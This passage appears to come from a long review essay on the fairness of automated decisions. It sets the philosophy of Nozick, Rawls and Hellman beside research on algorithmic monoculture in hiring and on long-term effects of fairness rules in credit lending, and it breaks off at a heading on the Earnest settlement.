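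Automated decisions often fail Nozick's two conditions. The starting point must be just, and he includes a principle of rectification for when past theft or fraud shaped what people own. Each later step must also be a legitimate transfer, typically a gift or trade of what someone owns. Nozick's argument applies reasonably well to a private lender that refuses a loan, because the lender is keeping its own money. It applies poorly to a city's repair crews, because the city spends public money on residents who have not agreed to wait. Liscow cites Nozick for the principle that government must be "neutral between its citizens".

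John Rawls thought that fair steps could lead from a fair start to an unfair situation. In *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1978), he argues that justice applies first to the way a society's major institutions fit together into one system and shape the division of advantages among people. Each agreement may be fair when people make it, but the results of many agreements accumulate and can eventually destroy the conditions that made free and fair agreement possible, which he calls background justice.

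A game of chance illustrates how this can happen. A thousand people start with $100 each and repeatedly bet a fifth of their money on a fair coin toss. Someone who wins once and loses once has $96, whichever came first. After 50 tosses, the expected average is still $100, but the median player has about $36, and only about 24 percent of players have more than they started with.

Every player consented to every toss, so Nozick would see nothing to correct. Rawls would worry about what happens next, when someone with $36 has to bargain over a job or a home with someone who has thousands. He gave institutions the task of preventing this, through measures such as taxes on income and inheritance, because no workable rule could require individuals to trace the distant effects of each bargain. People would remain free to make their own agreements within those institutions.

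The two philosophers disagree about what makes a step just. Nozick considers a transfer just if people own what they transfer and agree to transfer it. Rawls thinks the fairness of an agreement also depends on the circumstances in which people make it, so someone has to keep checking them. His argument only weakly supports a complaint about one clinic, because a clinic is not a major institution of society. It applies better to credit scores, which affect loans, housing and insurance at once.

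### Adding to an earlier wrong

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that people who had no part in an injustice still have a moral reason not to make it worse when they decide how to treat its victims. On her account, decision-makers compound an injustice when they take the injustice or its immediate effects as their reason for acting, and thereby deepen or entrench the harm.

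In one of her cases, Amy is a victim of domestic abuse and therefore more likely than other women to die in the coming year. A life insurer that charges her more to reflect that risk accurately adds to the harm the abuse has already done. In another, Darnell earns little because employers discriminated against him. A lender stops using income to assess borrowers and has software find other predictors, such as credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination has probably affected all of these too, so the new method may compound the injustice just as using income did.

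The data in both cases are correct. A reviewer who checked the insurer's price or the lender's prediction would approve it, and a more accurate model would not fix the problem. Hellman distinguishes this problem from cases where injustice has made the data inaccurate, as when biased managers underrate women's work. Better measurement can fix those errors.

Hellman's claim is modest, because other reasons can outweigh her principle. For example, a person may leave an abusive partner even if the partner's own childhood abuse explains his behaviour. Hellman also allows that in hiring and lending, the principle may help only applicants who fall just short of the standard.

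Decision-makers seldom know for certain why two groups differ. Hellman answers that they should act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason to avoid compounding injustice weakens as the link to injustice becomes less likely. It is also unclear why injustice should matter more than bad luck. Each late slot at the clinic compounds an injustice if the town unfairly denied the south side a decent bus service, but a misfortune if a river makes the route slow. Hellman leaves open whether people should avoid compounding misfortune as well. Her principle therefore doesn't condemn a large gap between groups in itself, and anyone who relies on it has to investigate what caused the gap.

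### Who answers for the total?

Responsibility is easier to assign for the clinic's group gap than for the closure of Kahn's railway, where nobody who drove to Ithaca on a fine day deserves blame. The clinic is a single organisation that chose one rule and made all 2,000 bookings, so it produced the whole gap, even if no member of staff intended it. It also holds the records that would reveal the gap and can change the rule.

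Responsibility is harder to assign when a landlord, an insurer and a lender each turn down the same person without knowing about the others. Each caused only one refusal, so blaming any of them for all three would be an exaggeration. Hellman's principle applies to each organisation's own contribution. Rawls's division of labour would have a public institution that can see all three monitor the total. Neither approach requires blaming one organisation for the total, since an institution can have a duty to correct a result it did not cause.

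A lender may still object that it should not be held responsible for past discrimination. Suppose it loses $6,000 whenever a borrower defaults. A borrower with a 7 percent chance of default then costs it $120 more, on average, than one with a 5 percent chance. If past discrimination explains the difference, the lender did not create that cost, but someone has to bear it. If a tenth of its borrowers are in this position, spreading the cost over all of them would add $12 to each loan. The other borrowers could fairly say they did nothing wrong, but so could the higher-risk borrowers, who have already borne the discrimination itself.

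Hellman suggests that insurers could spread the cost of covering domestic violence victims across all their customers, but an insurer that did so alone would lose business to cheaper rivals. She concludes that a law binding every insurer may be necessary. She cites a 2015 count of 42 American states that had banned at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against these victims.

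## What happens when many institutions turn away the same people?

Someone turned down by one lender can usually try another, so a refusal does the most harm when the other lenders refuse her too. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three companies hiring from a pool that includes ten excellent candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two of the ten. If all three reject the same two, those candidates get no offers, but if each rejects a different two, with no overlap, all ten get at least two offers. Every company's error rate is 20 percent in both cases, so a reviewer who checked one company at a time could not tell the cases apart.

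Losing their only offer harms a person far more than losing one of two, so any total of that person's burdens should give the last refusal more weight than the first.

### Why refusals coincide

*Algorithmic monoculture* occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. It can lead to *outcome homogenization*, in which many decision-makers refuse the same people more often than chance would predict. The simplest cause is a shared model. If two employers buy the same model, an applicant who scores badly at the first will score just as badly at the second.

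Separate models can also make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses this problem for several decision-makers, such as banks, whose models come from one dataset. Suppose one borrower in 1,000 belongs to a small group that repays reliably but looks unusual on paper. A random sample of 1,000 past borrowers has a 37 percent chance of including nobody from this group. Every model trained on that sample may then reject the whole group, and training more models on it would not help. A sample of 5,000 would reduce the chance to less than 1 percent.

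Other errors come from random choices that the training software makes. Retraining on the same data with new random choices can produce models that are all accurate but fail different people. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the chance that every model fails a given person shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows.

### Measuring homogenization

In 2022 a team led by Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford University, proposed a measure of homogenization. It divides the observed rate at which every system fails a person by the rate expected if failures were independent. If $f_j$ is the share of people whom system $j$ fails, then for $k$ systems

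$$H=\frac{\text{share of people whom all } k \text{ systems fail}}{f_1\times f_2\times\cdots\times f_k}$$

If three lenders each refuse 20 percent of applicants and decide independently, all three would refuse the same 0.8 percent, or 8 people in 1,000. If all three actually refuse the same 80 people in 1,000, the ratio of actual to expected shared refusals is 10. Lenders with identical software would all refuse the same 200, for a ratio of 25. The highest possible ratio depends on how often the lenders refuse. If each refused half its applicants, the ratio could not exceed 4, even though half of all applicants might get no loan from any of them. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the share of applicants refused by all three.

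Bommasani's team trained models on standard fairness datasets and found that sharing training data reliably increased homogenization, usually more for individuals than for groups. They also tested foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, and got mixed results that depended on how they adapted the model.

Toups and colleagues then studied commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, using tests from 2020 to 2022. The systems recognised spoken commands, judged emotions from faces, or classified the sentiment of a text. On one set of recordings of spoken digits, three systems failed on 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 percent of recordings. If these failures had been independent, all three systems would have failed together on 2.7 percent of recordings. They failed together on 12.9 percent, about 4.9 times as many. Across all eleven datasets,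 the published failure rates imply that joint failures were from about 3 to about 260 times as common as they would have been if failures were independent. The highest ratio comes from an easy speech dataset on which all three systems failed together only 1 percent of the time.

Improving a system did little for the people whom every system failed. When one system improved, only about 10 percent of its gains were on cases that both competing systems had also got wrong, although those cases made up 27 percent of its possible gains. Human experts can also make mistakes on the same cases. In a comparison of skin diagnoses, dermatologists' results were more homogeneous than the models' results, though only the models' results became more homogeneous on images of darker skin.

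### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real decisions, uses records of about 4.2 million job applications from 2018 to 2022. All the applicants had played online games run by pymetrics, a company whose software scored their play and recommended some of them to employers. Employers made the final decision but were unlikely to consider anyone the software had not recommended. The company kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them, so one poor performance could count against the applicant at every pymetrics client during that time.

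Ten percent of the people who applied to four positions received no recommendation. The figure would have been about 3 percent if each position had independently rejected 41.8 percent of its applicants, the overall average. Four percent of those who applied to ten positions received no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, based on each position's own rejection rate, and found that more people were rejected by every position they applied to than expected by chance, at every number of applications.

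The researchers also ran the vendor's models on a random sample of applicants to see what would have happened if everyone had applied everywhere. Each of the 939 people they could score would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of the 495 models. Since nobody applies to every job, they also simulated people applying only to jobs that similar applicants had sought. These people needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected from every one below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

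The same records show how combining positions can hide a group difference. Over all positions, the software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. When each position was tested separately, about 11 percent of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and 26 percent of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

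For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Total rejections there closely matched what independent decisions would produce, which Bommasani and colleagues take as a sign that excess rejection may be distinctive of centralised screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed the applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had few real differences to agree about. Real applicants differ in ability and experience, and recruiters would have agreed about some of them even without pymetrics.

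### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies, so employers that buy the best model from each supplier may get less variety than they expect.

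Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models, the newest from late 2024, rate 60 real résumés against job descriptions. In a simulated market, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants rated highest. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interviews. With a different model at each firm, about 20 percent got none. If every firm had used the same model, 75 percent would have got none. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been poor candidates for the job.

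Mila Gorecki and Moritz Hardt tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025). They found that the models were similar, but that systematic exclusion with no recourse was rare. Rewording the instructions to a single model also produced some variety in its predictions.

### What counts as chance?

All these comparisons depend on how often independent decisions would turn away the same people. The three lenders can reach a ratio of 10 without sharing any software or data, because they can all see the same risk. Suppose a tenth of applicants have very unstable incomes, and each lender refuses 92 percent of them and 12 percent of everyone else. Each lender then refuses 20 percent overall. Even if the lenders decide independently within each group, all three will refuse 7.9 percent of applicants, about ten times the 0.8 percent that the formula gives.

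In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found a similar effect in tests of language models. Two models may both fail a question because it is hard. When the researchers accounted for the difficulty of the questions, most of the excess agreement in earlier studies shrank, and some became slightly negative.

But this correction can also hide monoculture, because researchers usually estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, the questions those models all got wrong seemed hard, so the excess agreement disappeared. It returned when they added models from other companies. They recommend testing a varied set of models against several baselines and deciding in advance which kinds of agreement should not count as monoculture. A lender's critics and its lawyers would probably disagree about which kinds to exclude.

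### When a better algorithm makes hiring worse

Shared software can lower the overall quality of decisions even when it is more accurate, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can have its own recruiters rank the candidates or use a more accurate ranking available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

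A small example shows how this works. Three candidates are worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the shared ranking does so 60 percent of the time. With errors drawn from the Mallows model, a standard model in which rankings become less likely the more pairs they put in the wrong order, a firm can expect to gain:

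| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | $62,100 | $61,400 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | $63,800 | $61,800 |

Each firm gains by choosing the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. But when both choose it, each expects $61,800, $300 less than if both had relied on their own recruiters. The firm that hires second gets the shared list's second choice, whereas its own recruiters would have given it a fresh opinion.

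Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions on the rankings, there is always a more accurate shared ranking that has this effect. But if the shared ranking is accurate enough, both firms do better with it. Kim and colleagues simulated a market using résumés they had rated by hand. In that market, firms did best with the newest models, even though these were more correlated than a random selection of models.

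### Is systemic exclusion a wrong in itself?

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an applicant is wronged when the same algorithm governs so many decisions that she is shut out of a whole field, which they call systemic exclusion. An arbitrary refusal by one employer need not wrong her, they argue, because she can apply elsewhere. In *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues note that on this view systemic exclusion is unfair even if the algorithm is highly accurate overall. Unlike Hellman's principle about compounding injustice, Creel and Hellman's argument doesn't depend on any earlier wrong, and it applies even if the excluded people have no race, sex or other social identity in common.

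Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues support their argument with an imaginary society in which a contest at age sixteen decides who becomes a warrior, and warriors receive all the wealth and esteem. Even if every child trained equally well and the contest measured fighting skill perfectly, people with other talents would have no way to succeed. The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin calls such a narrow point a bottleneck. He judges its severity by how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls access to those opportunities, separately from whether the test is justified.

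Creel has since argued that excluded people could reasonably reject a monoculture if an alternative that adds little burden would exclude fewer people. She prefers that each firm add some randomness to its screening, so that someone screened out by one firm has a chance of human consideration at the next.

### The case for a single algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes systemic exclusion more likely. Their main argument is that the number of jobs determines how many people are left out. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be jobless whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. With a shared ranking, the first employer hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on, so rejection by one does not mean rejection by all. Separate algorithms would leave fewer people jobless if employers hired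 everyone above a fixed score, but only because employers would then fill more jobs, which Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to expect.

The ten people left jobless may not be the same under a shared algorithm as under separate ones. A critic might worry that a biased shared algorithm could shut out an entire racial group, while 90 separate algorithms are unlikely to share the same bias. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms can also exclude people whom none of them ranks near the bottom. Someone could be every employer's second choice and still have no job. If nothing is known about the algorithms' biases, any given group is equally likely to be shut out under either system. A shared algorithm is riskier if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, and separate algorithms are riskier if none is.

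They also reject Creel's focus on human consideration. A sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the start of the season, and passing a screening stage is often worth little to someone who never hears about it and doesn't get the job. Kim and colleagues' simulations partly support this emphasis on final outcomes. When 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, those hired got jobs they liked better if every firm used the same model, because the top candidates had offers from every firm and could choose. With a shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one only doubled an applicant's chances, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random, so people with less time to apply were at less of a disadvantage.

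Cumulative burden depends mostly on whether the same people lose every year. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared algorithm could produce more turnover in who is rejected than separate algorithms. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates Ann, Ben, Cal, and another ranks them Cal, Ben, Ann. Each hires its first choice, so Ben is left without a job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, Ben is jobless again. If they had shared a single ranking, reversing it would have moved the last candidate to the top. This example assumes that the rankings change. But if employers reward recent experience, a year without work lowers a candidate's ranking for the next year, and a shared algorithm applies that penalty everywhere. Separate algorithms that all reward experience would have much the same effect.

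Hedden and Raghavan accept that a single ordinary algorithm can lose useful information, as in Raghavan's earlier work with Kleinberg. Their answer is an *ensemble*, which combines many algorithms into one. In their simulations of 1,000 candidates, the typical error in each firm's estimate of a candidate's value was half the spread of true values. Averaging 25 such estimates would cut the error to a tenth of the spread. Firms that shared the average hired the best candidates, followed closely by firms with separate estimates, while firms that shared one ordinary estimate did worse.

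The ensemble did well because each firm's errors were independent. If all 25 estimates undervalued the same candidate by the same amount, so would their average. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that structural biases can cause all equally good models to treat some qualified people as risky. Hedden and Raghavan also concede that ensembles may be impractical. An ensemble of recruiters' judgements, for example, would still need every recruiter to assess every candidate, which defeats much of the purpose of automation.

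### What evidence would decide between them?

The dispute depends partly on whether institutions fill a fixed number of places or accept everyone above a fixed score. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that lending resembles hiring, because creditors have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend. But if the three lenders refuse anyone whose risk of default is too high and leave the remaining money unlent, switching from independent decisions to identical software would raise the share of applicants who get no loan from 0.8 to 20 percent. Comparing total lending before and after lenders adopted the same software would help show which description is more accurate.

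Hedden and Raghavan call for natural experiments, in which a market moves towards or away from monoculture for reasons unrelated to the applicants. For example, a vendor might close, or employers in similar cities might adopt its software in different years. Researchers would have to follow applicants across employers for several years and record who found work. The pymetrics records link a person's applications to many employers and show who failed the screening, but they don't show who ended up jobless.

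They also don't show whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well. To find out, some employers would have to hire a few randomly chosen applicants whom the software rejects. The same trial could compare an ensemble's predictions with those of separate models.

Hedden and Raghavan's doubts about exclusion would be well founded if shared software changed neither the number of jobless people nor how quickly they found work. But the same people could remain jobless for longer even if the total number stayed the same. In that case, the argument about a fixed number of jobs would not refute Creel and Hellman's objection.

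## What happens in lending?

Getting a loan can leave a borrower worse off, whereas getting an interview rarely harms a job applicant. If the borrower defaults, her credit score falls, and the next lender may refuse her or charge her more. Lenders can burden people by refusing them or by lending to them when they are unlikely to repay, and a rule that reduces refusals may increase defaults. Researchers have studied this conflict mostly with simulations, which require them to assume how a loan or a refusal changes a person's prospects.

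### A model of one round of lending

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a simple model that several later teams adapted. A bank sees each applicant's credit score $x$ and decides by a fixed rule. For a given group, $\pi(x)$ is the share of people with score $x$, $\tau(x)$ is the share of those people who get a loan, and $\rho(x)$ is their probability of repaying. Repayment raises a borrower's score by $c_+$ points and default lowers it by $c_-$ points. The expected change for one borrower and the average change for the whole group are

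$$\Delta(x)=c_+\,\rho(x)-c_-\,(1-\rho(x)) \qquad\qquad \Delta\mu=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

A refusal leaves the score where it was, so people without loans add nothing to the sum.

Liu and colleagues assume that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then raises the expected score if the borrower's chance of repaying is above two thirds. If the bank loses 4 on each default for every 1 it earns on a repaid loan, it makes money only on borrowers whose chance of repaying is above 80 percent. Between two thirds and 80 percent, a loan helps the borrower on average but costs the bank money.

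In this model, a bank needs a higher chance of repayment to expect a profit than a borrower needs to expect a higher score, so a bank that cares only about profit never lowers a group's average score. A lender whose interest and fees are so high that it loses only 1 on each default could lower it, because it would lend to anyone with a better than even chance of repaying, including people whose scores would fall on average.

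### The outcome curve

Suppose the bank lends to the top 10 percent of a group by score, then the top 20 percent, and so on. Liu and colleagues plot the group's average score change against the share of the group that gets loans, and call this the *outcome curve*. The curve rises while the next person in line has a better than two-thirds chance of repaying, then falls, and may drop below zero. They call the region below zero *active harm*. A group suffers *relative harm* if its average score changes less favourably than it would if the bank only maximised profit.

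Suppose a smaller group makes up 18 percent of the population. Its members, divided into fifths from highest score to lowest, repay with probabilities of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent. Lending to the top fifth raises the group's average score by 10.5 points, and lending to the top two fifths raises it by 12. With three fifths the gain shrinks to 4.5 points, and with four fifths the average falls by 12. The gain falls to zero when about 65 percent of the group has loans.

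In the larger group, the five fifths repay with probabilities of 98, 96, 94, 92 and 60 percent. A bank that loses 4 per default would choose these policies:

| Bank's rule | Smaller group with loans | Larger group with loans | Smaller group's score | Larger group's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 20% | 80% | +10.5 | +51.0 |
| Equal opportunity | 60% | 78% | +4.5 | +49.7 |
| Demographic parity | 80% | 80% | −12.0 | +51.0 |

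Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of both groups. It could do this by lending less to the larger group, but that group has more than four times as many people. Turning away its fourth fifth would reduce the bank's profit more than lending to the smaller group's fourth fifth, even though most people in that fifth default. Equal opportunity requires the bank to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay, here 84 percent. The smaller group still gains under this rule, but less than when the bank ignores fairness.

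The gap in average scores widens under all three rules, by 40.5 points under maximum profit, 45 under equal opportunity and 63 under demographic parity. The profit-seeking bank lowers neither group's average, but it gives most of the larger group, and only a minority of the smaller group, a chance to raise their scores. Liu and colleagues note that the harm of wrongful refusals appears in their model as this kind of widening gap.

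They also suggest a more direct approach, in which the bank limits how much profit it will give up and then maximises the disadvantaged group's score gain. In the example, a bank that could give up enough profit would lend to 40 percent of the smaller group, the rate at which that group's score gain is highest. This works only if the bank can predict how loans will affect people.

### What happened with real credit scores

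Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The scores and the repayment rates for Black and white people are real, although people counted as defaulting if they fell 90 days behind on any account, new or existing. The researchers chose the score changes and the bank's profits, and no lender used the rules they compared.

When a default cost the bank 4 times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity led to so much lending that the Black group's average score was expected to fall. Equal opportunity and maximum profit both raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost 10 times what a repaid loan earned, the bank needed a 91 percent chance of repayment to break even. It lent to fewer people, and none of the three rules, including demographic parity, lowered the average.

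Equal opportunity did well on these data, but Liu and colleagues prove that it can also cause active harm, and can even lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit. Both criteria are more likely to help if the bank underestimates a group's scores, because it then starts out lending too little. Both also generally require a separate cut-off for each group, which may face legal challenges.

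### Many rounds

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, studied where repeated decisions eventually lead. They follow the share of each group that is creditworthy, $\alpha_t$, which the lender cannot observe directly. If $g_1$ is the chance that a creditworthy person stays creditworthy until the next round, and $g_0$ is the chance that someone else becomes so, then

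$$\alpha_{t+1}=g_1\,\alpha_t+g_0\,(1-\alpha_t) \qquad\qquad \alpha^*=\frac{g_0}{g_0+1-g_1}$$

where $\alpha^*$ is the level at which the share stops changing if the two chances stay fixed. Both chances depend on how many people the lender approves and how approval affects them.

Loan approval might give people a "leg-up", for example by paying for training, or it might make them less motivated to stay creditworthy. Suppose the leg-up raises the chance of being creditworthy next time from 70 to 90 percent for people who already are, and from 20 to 40 percent for everyone else. In the opposite case, approval lowers both chances by 20 percentage points. A strict lender approves 80 percent of creditworthy people and 20 percent of the rest, while a lenient one approves 90 and 40 percent.

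| Effect of approval | Creditworthy in the long run, strict lender | Creditworthy in the long run, lenient lender |
|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | 63% | 70% |
| Less motivation | 58% | 53% |

Fairness criteria usually make a lender more lenient towards the disadvantaged group, so their long-run effect also depends on whether approval does more to help borrowers improve or to reduce their motivation. Zhang and colleagues prove this for two groups whose scores are equally informative but whose members respond differently to decisions. Both demographic parity and equal opportunity narrow the gap between the groups in the first case and widen it in the second. If the groups would have become equal anyway but their scores mean different things, either criterion can create a gap.

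Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations that started from the 2003 credit data and assumed a leg-up. Demographic parity generally produced more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity did, whereas in Liu and colleagues' example it did the most damage. The results differ mainly because the teams make different assumptions about an applicant who can't yet repay. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, approval improves her prospects, while in Liu and colleagues' model, she will probably default and lose 150 points.

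Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google simulated a model like Liu and colleagues' for many rounds, with credit scores rising after repayment and falling after default. Srinivasan (2020) reports in *ML-fairness-gym* that the bank that followed equal opportunity gave the disadvantaged group significantly more loans than the profit-seeking bank did, but also widened the gap in credit scores. Whether the group was better off depends on whether one counts refusals or lost points. A measure of cumulative burden would have to include both and convert each refusal into an equivalent number of credit score points.

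The Google team also found that a bank can meet equal opportunity in every round and still fail it over the whole period. Suppose a bank approves 50 percent of creditworthy applicants from each group in a bad year and 90 percent in a good year. One group has 300 creditworthy applicants in the bad year and 100 in the good year, and the other has the reverse. Over both years, the bank approves 60 percent of the first group's creditworthy applicants and 80 percent of the second's, a gap that an auditor who checked each year separately would miss.

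### Does fairness cost less over time?

Lenders often object that fairness reduces profit. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) defines the price of fairness as the share of the maximum profit that a lender gives up to keep the gap between groups' average scores below a set limit. In a single round, that price can be close to 100 percent, even if the groups start with nearly identical scores. In an extreme case, where only one group has members who can repay and the gap is already at the limit, every good loan would break the rule.

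Over many rounds the price can be much lower, because a loan that loses money now may create a good customer. Suppose a borrower has a 75 percent chance of repaying, so a bank with the 4-to-1 costs expects to lose 0.25 on her. If she repays, her score rises, her chance of repaying the next loan might be 90 percent, and the bank would expect to gain 0.5 on it. If she defaults, the bank stops lending to her. Over both rounds, the bank expects to gain 0.125.

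Jabbari and Wang study a policy of "long-term investment", in which a lender makes loans to people whose scores should rise on average, even at a short-term loss. In a simulation of a million synthetic borrowers over 100 rounds, the policy reduced the gap in scores and earned more than any of three alternatives, including one that maximised each round's profit. They used the real 2003 scores only for the single-round test.

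Their proof requires strong assumptions. In the version where the score changes after every loan, borrowers who qualify must almost never default, although the simulation worked well without meeting all the conditions. The model also has only one lender. If the borrower in the example took her second loan from a rival, the first bank would bear the loss and the rival would collect the profit.

The policy also permanently excludes some people. It never lends to anyone whose score would be expected to fall, and a refusal leaves that person's score unchanged, so they are no closer to a loan in round 100 than in round 1. The average gap can shrink while this smaller set of people is refused in every round.

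Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask whether a lender that gives little weight to fairness will regret it. They look only one round ahead. The lender uses past data to choose a weight for fairness between 0 and 1, then applies the same cut-offs again after its first decisions have changed people's scores. In their main simulations with the 2003 data, a refusal also lowers the applicant's score by 50 points.

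If fairness meant reducing the refusal rate of the worse-off group, any weight below about 0.19 could be replaced by a higher one that left at least one of the lender and that group better off and neither worse off. At a weight of about 0.19, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same. The 0.19 figure depended on how many points repayment added. It was about 0.09 when repayment added only 37.5 points and 0.27 when it added 150.

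The lender did not benefit when fairness meant equalising the two groups' refusal rates. In that case, it raised the cut-off for white applicants, who made up 88 percent of the population, and lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants.

Valdrighi and colleagues also show that a lender's decisions can become more accurate because its loans have harmed people. They simulated a case in which repaying a loan added nothing to a borrower's score and defaulting lowered it by 150 points. As the lender gave more weight to fairness, it approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, and their average chance of repaying fell, but the lender's accuracy improved. Refusing someone with a 45 percent chance of repaying is a mistake 45 percent of the time. If she gets a loan, defaults and ends up with a 20 percent chance, refusing her next time is a mistake only 20 percent of the time.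 A reviewer who checked only whether each decision was correct would see progress. One who also looked at profit would have had some warning, because the lender's profit did not improve.

### Applicants who stop applying

In most of these models, every applicant keeps applying. Real applicants may give up after being refused, which can make a lender look fairer than it is. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 creditworthy applicants from one group. If only those 60 apply again the next year, the approval rate could rise to 100 percent under the same rule. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* reports this kind of false improvement in simulations with synthetic data, when the lender followed no fairness rule and disadvantaged applicants dropped out.

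Lenders also rarely learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) presents a learning method that accounts for these missing outcomes. In a simple simulated market, it was as fair as a method given everyone's outcomes. Other algorithms designed for fairness behaved like one with no fairness goal and failed to correct unfairness in the population as a whole.

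More equal approval rates may not lead to more equal credit scores. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) simulates repeated lending cycles under two models. The fairer model narrowed the approval gap, but the disadvantaged group's scores barely improved under either one. Tools such as *FairSense* (2025) let researchers vary the assumptions in a simulation and see which ones matter most, but they can't establish which assumptions are true.

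*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) explains why researchers rely on simulation to study long-term harm. Measuring it directly would mean using lending rules they expect to fail, which would be unethical and incompatible with fair-lending regulations. Existing datasets are not enough because each is a snapshot of lending under a single rule. In the paper's own model, each group's application rate responds to past decisions.

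Lenders' ordinary cut-offs may partly solve this problem. Applicants just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, so a researcher who followed both groups for five years could measure how a loan or a refusal affected their later scores. That would test the assumed gains and losses without a new lending rule. But it would reveal little about people far below the cut-off, who might receive loans under demographic parity.

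### Records of real borrowers

Liu, Zhang, Jabbari, Valdrighi and their colleagues ran simulations based on real credit scores, but these all start from the same 2003 data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across four separate datasets. Research on actual credit files and mortgages provides better evidence of how lenders treat groups differently, but less evidence about whether the differences grow.

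*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that widely used credit scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups in the United States. The main cause was the information in their credit files, which often record few past loans, rather than the scoring formula. Scores were 5 to 10 percent less accurate for low-income and minority borrowers, according to a summary on the philanthropy website Giving Compass.

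Blattner and Nelson used anonymous credit records of 50 million people, according to Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit*. To estimate whether refused mortgage applicants would have defaulted, they looked at how those applicants had kept up with other debts, such as car loans. This partly solves the problem of missing outcomes, but only for applicants with other debts.

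A thin file, one with little credit history, can hurt a good borrower even if the lender is unbiased. Suppose a lender requires an 80 percent chance of repayment, and applicants on average have a 70 percent chance. One applicant's record points to 90 percent. If her file is long, the lender might give her record a weight of 0.8 and the average a weight of 0.2, for an estimate of 86 percent, and approve her. If her file is thin, the lender might give her record a weight of only 0.4, for an estimate of 78 percent, and refuse her. Since many lenders use the same credit scores, others may refuse her too.

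Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for all groups would cut disparities in mortgage approval rates by about half. The estimate comes from a statistical model of the mortgage market, not from an actual change in scoring. It is compatible with the finding by Moon and colleagues that more accurate scores can widen gaps, because they considered greater accuracy for everyone, while Blattner and Nelson considered bringing the less accurate scores up to the standard of the others.

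Thin files could also create a feedback loop, in which a refused applicant has no chance to build a longer file and so gets refused again. The evidence on noisy scores supports the claim that thin files make good borrowers harder to recognise, but confirming the loop would also require showing that refusals keep files thin.

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, used American mortgage records to compare traditional predictions of default with those of machine learning. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than other borrowers to gain from machine learning. According to a summary of the research by FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies financial technology, approvals would probably rise for all groups, but average prices could also rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

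This research uses data on real mortgages and defaults to predict approvals and prices under machine learning. Approval rates alone don't measure the burden of a higher price. On a 30-year mortgage of $300,000, for instance, an interest rate of 6.25 percent instead of 6 percent costs about $49 more a month, or roughly $17,500 over the life of the loan.

### The Earnest settlement

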